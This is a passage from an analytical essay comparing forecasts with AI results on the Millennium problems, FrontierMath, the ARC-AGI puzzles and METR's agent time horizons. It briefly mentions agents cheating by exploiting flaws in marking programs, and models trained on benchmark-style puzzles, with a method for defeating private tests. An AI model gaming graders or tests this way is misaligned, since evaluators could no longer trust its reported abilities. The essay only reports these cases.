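The forecasts can still be compared with the events people had in mind. Linear interpolation between the experts' 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 gives even odds in mid-2038, about 12.8 years after the survey. OpenAI published its proof one year after the survey, for a wait ratio of about 0.08. Some respondents had added time for the Clay Institute's procedures. If all respondents had allowed seven years, as in Perelman's case, their forecast for the proof itself would have been mid-2031, and the ratio would be about 0.17. On either assumption, AI reached this milestone even earlier, relative to the forecast, than it reached olympiad gold.

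The 10% forecast for 2027 is harder to fault than the 2040 forecast, because the two-year rule gave respondents a good reason to answer low. The median expert thought there was a 40% chance that AI would not have contributed to any accepted solution by 2040, even though 15 years was enough time for a solution and a slow review. Two solutions then came within eleven weeks. They are not independent evidence, since both relied on the same generation of models and Alpöge worked on both problems.

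The question was also easier than it looked in one respect, because solving any one of the problems would settle it. Forecasters therefore needed to judge the problem best suited to AI more than the difficulty of a typical one. OpenAI's wider results show how much room there is to select problems that suit AI. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on roughly 9% of them.

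After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky, who in 2021 had given AI a higher chance of winning olympiad gold than Christiano had, wrote that people could previously wonder whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the sign of dangerously advanced AI.

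### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of math problems whose difficulty falls between olympiad problems and open ones. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 with hundreds of original, unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Each has a definite answer that a program can check and that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. At launch, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner who had looked at some of the hardest ones, expected that AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years.

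The original problems fall into three tiers. A quarter are at the level of a math olympiad or an advanced undergraduate course, half need graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter need an expert in the relevant specialty. Epoch AI later added a fourth tier of problems that take experts weeks or months.

In its first survey, in mid-2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best score on the first three tiers, which was 19% when the survey began. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the public expected only 50% by 2030. Of the experts, 23% had a median forecast for 2030 of at least 90%, which Murphy and colleagues defined as saturation.

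By September 2026 the best reported score on Tier 4 was 98%. This does not settle LEAP's question, which covers only the easier tiers and next resolves at the end of 2027. But a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should also exceed 90% on the easier ones, and the recorded maximum cannot fall, so the forecasts of 55% and 75% are almost certainly too low. The median expert expected models to improve from 19% to 75% by 2030, closing 69% of the gap to a perfect score. A score of 90% would close 88% of that gap, four years early.

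The experts' reasons help explain the error. Some thought the fastest gains were over, or that models would lack suitable training data because few people write out solutions to such problems. Those with higher forecasts pointed to older benchmarks such as the MATH test, on which one respondent recalled scores rising from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023. They also noted that mathematics is unusually well suited to training because a computer can check many answers and reward the model for correct ones.

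Several respondents justified low forecasts for the Millennium problems by citing FrontierMath, where models were solving under 10% of Tier 4 in the summer of 2025. They were right that Tier 4 scores and progress on the Millennium problems would move together. A year later, reports of near-perfect Tier 4 scores came in the same month as the Navier–Stokes proof.

### How people reacted

Mathematicians accepted the proofs faster than they could learn from them. The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the Riemann proof within a day. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were getting little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution two weeks after its release. Alpöge described the Riemann proof as both the loss of "a principal guiding light" and the dawn of something far greater across science.

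Most forecasters did not expect the Riemann proof so soon, even after September. According to Mowshowitz, the median Metaculus forecast for the hypothesis was about 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. The July forecast implies a wait ratio of at most 0.03. Mowshowitz adds that this comparison is slightly unfair because many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Still, although the median had become several years earlier within a few months, it was nearly a decade too late.

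Forecasts made by AI could be just as far off. In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and dismissed any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, traders on a real-money market raised the price of a contract on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low and the new one was an overreaction. The problem was still open in early December, so forecasters who had underestimated AI in mathematics may have begun to overestimate it.

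## The ARC-AGI puzzles

Most adults can solve many of the ARC-AGI puzzles without training, yet AI systems failed at most of them for about five years. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set in November 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and later added "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, to the name. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and a yearly contest. It has since released two harder versions, each after AI had made large gains on the previous one.

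### What the puzzles test

Chollet set out the reasoning behind the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can buy a high score on most tests, either with huge amounts of training data or by building knowledge of the task into the program. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. In outline, each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

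(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how much a solution that works on the test must differ from the simplest solution that fits the practice examples. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, the system that started with less knowledge and saw fewer examples counts as more intelligent.

The puzzles limit the knowledge and experience a solver can use, though they do not calculate this ratio. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only about three worked examples. The rules involve ideas small children already have, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. They involve no language or facts about the world. ARC Prize also keeps some puzzles private so that developers cannot solve them in advance and store the answers.

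Each example is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, and one wrong cell fails the puzzle. In one puzzle from the 2019 paper, a red object moves towards a blue one. In a simplified version, the first input shows a red bar near the top and a blue square near the bottom, and in the output the bar rests on the square. This pair fits both "move red down" and "move red towards blue until they touch". In the second pair, red starts on the left and moves right until it touches blue, which rules out "move red down". The test input has red at the bottom and blue at the top, so the solver should move red up, although no example showed anything moving up. Memorising this rule would not help with the next puzzle, which might require counting shapes instead.

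### Version 1 and OpenAI's o3

Two people who tried the private puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved all of them. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower scores for AI. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. The record was 33% in early 2024 and 55.5% by the end of that year's contest. Nobody won the $600,000 prize offered for reaching 85%.

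On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced results for its reasoning model o3. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had not published, using six attempts per puzzle to settle on an answer. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle and about 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5%. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

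The cost of these runs is uncertain because the model had no price when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other OpenAI models and has revised its estimate twice. Its latest figures are $26 per puzzle for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the more expensive one, while *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives $200 and $20,000. Paying a person costs about $5 per puzzle. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored 53% at its medium setting.

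At least one forecast gave a date for this milestone. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened on July 24, 2024, and its median forecast was July 8, 2026. The question resolved 149 days after it opened, on the day of the o3 announcement. If the forecasts date from the opening day, the wait ratio is 0.21. The milestone also came before the forecast's first quartile, which was in June 2025. But only four people had made a forecast, so this underprediction is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

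Manifold's prediction market on the same event, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, had a cost limit of roughly $10,000 and resolved as no for 2024. On the 400 public puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% in its cheaper run and 91.5% in its expensive run, which went far over the limit. A forecaster who gave a score of 85% a low chance that year was therefore wrong on Metaculus but right on Manifold.

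### Version 2

ARC Prize launched version 2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but changed the puzzles so that trying many simple programs was less likely to solve them. A puzzle may combine several rules, or change how a rule applies depending on a marker in the grid. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The often-quoted human score of 100% is for the group as a whole. The average tester scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

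The best models scored 3.0% on version 2 in May 2025, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise. When o3 appeared in December 2024, Chollet wrote that version 2 might reduce its score to under 30% even with heavy computing. The released o3's 3.0% fits that forecast, although Chollet was writing about a different o3 model.

Scores rose quickly in the second half of 2025, and systems differed greatly in cost. The Opus result in the table comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and the other figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

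| System, late 2025 | Score on version 2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq, a start-up, raised Gemini's score by 23 points without changing the model. Its harness had the model repeatedly propose a solution, check it against the examples and revise it, which cost about 38 times as much.

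Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. Traders doubted that any model would pass 90% by the end of March. Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* put the chance at 32% early that month and 18% by March 24. No model did, and the best score in late April was 85.0%, from GPT-5.5, according to There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July. By November 20, GPT-6.2 held the record at 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists several models at 98.5% on version 1.

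Forecasts of version 2 scores were closer than those for the olympiad or the Millennium problems. In the summer of 2025, 124 people on Metaculus forecast the contest's top score at the end of August. Their median forecast in *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) was 24%. The winning entry scored 24.03% in November. Because that score came later and on a different set of puzzles, it does not settle how accurate the forecast was, but it suggests that the forecasters had a good idea of what cheap, open systems could do.

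They had less idea of what the leading companies could do. In October 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 6% chance that the top score that year would be at least 50%. Whether that forecast was badly wrong depends on whether the market counts Poetiq's 54%, which was achieved with a harness built for the puzzles.

A forecast with more participants was too low by any rule. In spring 2026, 724 people on Metaculus estimated that the highest version 2 score before 2027 would be 91.4%, according to a listing preserved by Longterm Wiki. They expected models to close 44% of the gap between Deep Think's 84.6% and a perfect score, but models had closed 73% by November. By July the median estimate on Metaculus had risen to 96.5%, slightly above the current record, which falls within the forecast's range of 94.4% to 98.3%. The later forecast was more accurate, but the improvement is modest because the forecasters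 had seen more of the year's results and had only a few points left to predict.

### Version 3

Version 3, which ARC Prize launched on March 25, 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and is not told the goal. The player must infer the rules and the goal by experimenting, then apply the lessons of each level to the next.

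The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it as

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is the median among first-time players who completed the level. If that figure is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. An AI with a total of 1% may have finished several easy levels with many wasted moves, since the total is not the share of games won.

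Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The advertised human score of 100% again refers to the group as a whole. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

Progress was slow for three months and then very fast. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. GPT-6 Astra followed on September 2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, at a cost of $26,098 (about $475 per game), and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", at $18,817 (about $342 per game). The foundation had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

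Neither Chollet nor the forecasting sites seem to have published dated forecasts of version 3 scores. ARC Prize says that before the launch it expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, since even an AI that won a game might need much more exploration. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize gave no date or probability for its expectation, so the result counts as a surprise rather than an underprediction.

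The table compares how long each version lasted.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early best AI score | 20% (2020) | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| First score of at least 85% | December 2024 | April 2026 | September 2026, with adapter |
| Time since launch | 61 months | 13 months | 5 months |

The 61 months exaggerate the contrast, since few people worked on version 1 at first. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 in prizes, while the 2024 contest offered more than $1 million. Even so, a forecast for version 3 based on how long either earlier version lasted would have been much too late.

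### What the adapter changes

A language model playing a game writes private reasoning before each move. The standard harness discards this reasoning after the move and keeps only the notes in the model's visible reply, so the model can't refer back to the reasoning later. In the set-up that OpenAI examined in July, the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it became too long.

The provider adapter uses two features that OpenAI already offers its customers. One passes the model's private reasoning on to the next turn, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and the other summarises a long history instead of deleting the start. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text.

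Astra's scores depended heavily on memory. With its private reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% in the adapter. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% with reasoning set to low. It may have scored higher with reasoning off because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many outlets did, because the first score used the adapter and the second used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. With settings similar to the adapter's, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games, so most of the rise to 99.9% must have come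 from the newer model.

A forecast from before September 2026 should be graded on the standard score of 62.7%, unless its rules specify another score. The foundation had stated at launch that official scores would come from one common set-up for all models, and the scores below 1% came from that set-up. A forecaster could not have known that ARC Prize would later accept a company's own memory system. The adapter's 99.9% is a better measure of how well the model plays in the conditions for which OpenAI built it. ARC Prize now reports both, so new forecast questions should specify which score they use. The score at launch was 0.5%, so the standard result closed about 63% of the gap to 100%, and the adapter result closed nearly all of it.

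ARC Prize had good reason to be strict. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 using a few public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also published a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games, and its high scores come from games that OpenAI could not inspect beforehand.

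### General ability or training for the format?

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. But OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training puzzles, which ARC Prize publishes for developers to use. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody could tell how much the training had helped.

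The evidence that models were trained on ARC-style puzzles is clearer for version 2. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt doesn't mention the benchmark or the colour each number stands for. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained many such puzzles, whether by accident or design.

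*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could defeat a private test. The developer has a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle is new to the model but closely resembles others it has practised. In 2019 Chollet wanted tasks for which nobody could easily generate more data, a condition that language models undermined by writing their own puzzles. His 2019 paper also warned that its claims might prove wrong if the puzzles had unintelligent shortcuts.

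Scores have also fallen with each new version. The released o3 fell from 53% on version 1 to 3% on version 2, and the leading models that followed Deep Think's 84.6% initially scored below 1% on version 3. In November 2026 a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the three versions. High scores on the grids should have carried over better if they reflected a fully general ability to learn. Part of the drop on version 3 may be due to the harness, since it also held back GPT-5.6.

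Heavy spending explains some of the early results. o3 used about 172 times as much computing power to gain its last 12 points, and Poetiq's gain was also expensive. Spending explains later results less well, because Astra's best run cost less than its run in the standard harness. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that engineering was now the main obstacle to accuracy on the first two versions, while solving them efficiently still required new scientific ideas. In June 2026, forecasters on Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* gave a 45% chance to an open-source system reaching 85% on version 2 within the contest's budget of about $0.42 per puzzle.

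Version 3 is the best evidence for general ability. Its private games were designed to differ from the 25 public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. Astra also invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. A company could still have trained a model on thousands of made-up games in the same style, and high scores alone can't rule that out. ARC Prize reported no sign of such training in Astra comparable to Gemini's colour codes.

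Chollet's position has changed less than the scores have. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues argued that AI could reliably automate tasks where it had enough knowledge and a way to check its answers, but that human reasoning did not depend on knowledge in the same way. They wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". Claude's part in the Riemann proof ten months later is some evidence against that view, although mathematics offers both plentiful knowledge and automatic checking. In September ARC Prize, in a post that Chollet reviewed, called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

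In December 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and self-improving AI for its next benchmarks. Neither is easy for ordinary people, which suggests that tasks of the kind Chollet described are getting harder to find.

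## The length of software tasks that AI agents can finish

An ARC-AGI puzzle takes most people a few minutes, but many of a programmer's tasks take hours or days. A model that does such work alone has to act as an agent, using tools and repeatedly choosing its own next step. METR, a research nonprofit, measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the number of hours it takes a skilled person.

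Time horizons are a good test of whether forecasters have caught up with AI. People who forecast the olympiad medal in 2022 had no trend line to extend. METR has published one for time horizons since March 2025, and anyone who expects it to continue can make a forecast with simple arithmetic. Forecasts made since then could be too slow only if the trend sped up or the forecaster didn't extend it.

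### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, which had 228 in the version it used for most of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The easiest are comparable to looking up a fact online, and the longest would take a person about 30 hours. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could be divided among 1,000 people.

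METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, gives them the same instructions as the agents and asks them to work as quickly as possible. About four people usually attempt each task, and the task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR lacked a valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

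Each model attempts each task six times, in a harness that limits how long it can run. METR chooses the harness using a separate set of practice tasks. After the runs, it checks them for cheating, such as an agent exploiting a flaw in the marking program.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

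ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which equal zero when p is 50%. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR finds the α and β that best match the results. Setting the left side to zero gives the 50% time horizon, t = 2^(α/β).

If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.6, the curve gives it a 77% chance of finishing a one-hour task, 65% for a two-hour task and 35% for an eight-hour task. The chance is 80% for a task of about 48 minutes, so the model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

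A four-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance varies from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed lacked an employee's background knowledge of a company's code, so a four-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in four hours.

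### The trend and its revisions

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, at about 50 minutes, and found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that growth might have sped up in 2024. The doubling time from 2024 alone was 118 days, or just under four months, but that estimate was based on little more than a year of models.

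In January 2026 METR revised its task collection, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The revision changed the recent trend more than the long-run trend.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
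| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. Among later models, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. These changes made the trend for later models steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

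METR published its next large update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks and tests of judgment, on which models did worse than people. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and, citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

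The table shows how far models have come. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's January estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
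| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from 12 to 40 hours in about seven months, doubling every four months. This comparison is rough because the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from the enlarged task set.

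### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later, after joining METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

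The longest horizon in early January was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. If horizons grow exponentially, then

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m ÷ doubling time in months)

If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would grow from 5 hours to 5 × 2^(12 ÷ 7), or about 16 hours, in a year. If it doubled every 3.5 months, the rate Cotra later calculated for 2025 alone, it would reach 5 × 2^(12 ÷ 3.5), or about 54 hours. Here are the results for the doubling times she could have used, and for METR's revised rate, which came out two weeks after her forecast.

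| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 16 hours |
| 6 months | Cotra's rule of thumb | 20 hours |
| 118 days | Trend since 2024, original paper | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 alone | 54 hours |
| 89 days | Trend since 2024, revised tasks | 87 hours |

Cotra used the rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year, which gave 20 hours, and raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. In her footnotes, she identified two mistakes. She had counted from the start of January, although Opus 4.5 came out on November 24. An extra month would have raised the 16 hours to 18 and the 54 hours to 66. She had also taken the faster trend seriously but not adjusted her numbers enough for it. The projections of 43 and 54 hours both exceed her 80th percentile, so she had given less than a 20% chance to outcomes that continued the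 most recent data. She concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide to the next one than the previous seven years.

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared about three weeks after the forecast. METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected an error in its analysis and lowered the figure to about 12. Steady growth from 5 hours in January to 24 in December would not have reached 12 hours until July.

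The interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours (31 including those of exactly eight hours). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts, including four that it solved every time. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

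The new guess is close to the 2025 trend extended from the higher starting point. A task length of 12 hours in early February, doubling every 3.5 months, would reach about 106 hours by the end of December (12 × 2^(11 ÷ 3.5)).

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, but the outcome so far falls at her 80th percentile, which is not extreme enough to show that her range was badly wrong. If the horizon grew steadily between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, it passed 24 hours in early June, less than five months after her forecast, which had allowed nearly twelve. The wait ratio is about 0.4, similar to the 0.35 for the XPT's AI experts on olympiad gold, although Cotra was forecasting less than a year ahead and had a published trend to work from.

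Cotra's March guess of 100 hours by the end of the year may prove too high. Horizons were at 40 hours in early September, so they would have to double every three months to reach 100, slightly faster than the reported 3.6 months. Models released since then could still get there. Her January guess was much too low, and she may have overcorrected in March after one new model. She might have learned from her mistake, but she also had a much more recent measurement in March.

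### What other forecasters expected

LEAP, the repeated survey of experts and superforecasters, asked about the 80% horizon between April 20 and May 11, 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, or one doubling every seven months. This was in effect a return to the 2019 to 2025 rate, although METR had estimated three months earlier that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already more than four fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the median forecast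 for December.

LEAP also asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in about September 2027. The experts' two answers are therefore consistent only if growth slows sharply after 2026. Some respondents may have expected that slowdown, and others may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

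If the 80% horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May, it would have reached eight hours by about October 2026. It may not have kept exactly to that pace, but LEAP's forecasts for the end of the year are almost certainly too low, and the experts' median year for eight-hour tasks is probably several years too late. Superforecasters came closer than experts on both questions, the reverse of the XPT's results on AI.

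A few months earlier, the same panel had underestimated progress on a narrower test, the hard section of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. In a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

This result looks less dramatic when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the section had 15 problems, so 14% is about two and 33% is five. When the survey began, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the problems that at least one model could solve. The reader is right that the best single score exaggerated the change in what AI could do overall. But LEAP had asked about the best single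 score, and the forecast for 2030 was still much too low. Forecasters also disagreed widely, with a quarter of superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

Progress on time horizons has disappointed some people. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks whose results are easy to check. By those arguments, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by then, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Growth had therefore sped up, but there was no very large jump, even though companies had trained much bigger models and greatly expanded reinforcement learning,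 in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

Greenblatt described the eight-hour figure as a fast case with reasonably good arguments behind it, not as a median, so it was not strictly an overprediction. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, only about half a year later than that case. Cotra calculated that the doubling time for all of 2025 was about 107 days, shorter than Greenblatt's estimate in August. METR's change of tasks may explain part of the difference. Still, someone who had lowered their expectations because of the first eight months of 2025 would soon have had to raise them.

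### How reliable are the time horizons?

The estimates for the strongest models depend on a small number of long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest. When models solve nearly every task, few failures remain from which to estimate their limit. On May 8, 2026, when METR published the result for Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours was above that threshold, so nobody could have checked it reliably until METR added longer tasks in November.

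Time horizons have no maximum, and their confidence intervals widen as fewer of the available tasks are too hard for a model. The top of the interval was 2.3 times the estimate for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times for Opus 4.6. Most tests instead give more precise scores near their ceiling, because the score of a model that answers 95% of questions correctly has little room to vary. Cotra regards the wider intervals as a strength of the measure, since uncertainty about a model should grow once no available task is too hard for it.

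METR's choice of models also affects forecasts based on its published figures. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not test every release. When it added Mythos Preview, it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The longest horizon METR has published is therefore a lower bound on the longest horizon of any public model.

METR also acknowledged in a March research note that its results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as models approached the limit of its tasks. The error it corrected that month had inflated recent models' 50% horizons more than those of older models, and the correction lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. But a 20% change equals only about a month of growth at the recent rate, much less than the errors in Cotra's first forecast or LEAP's.

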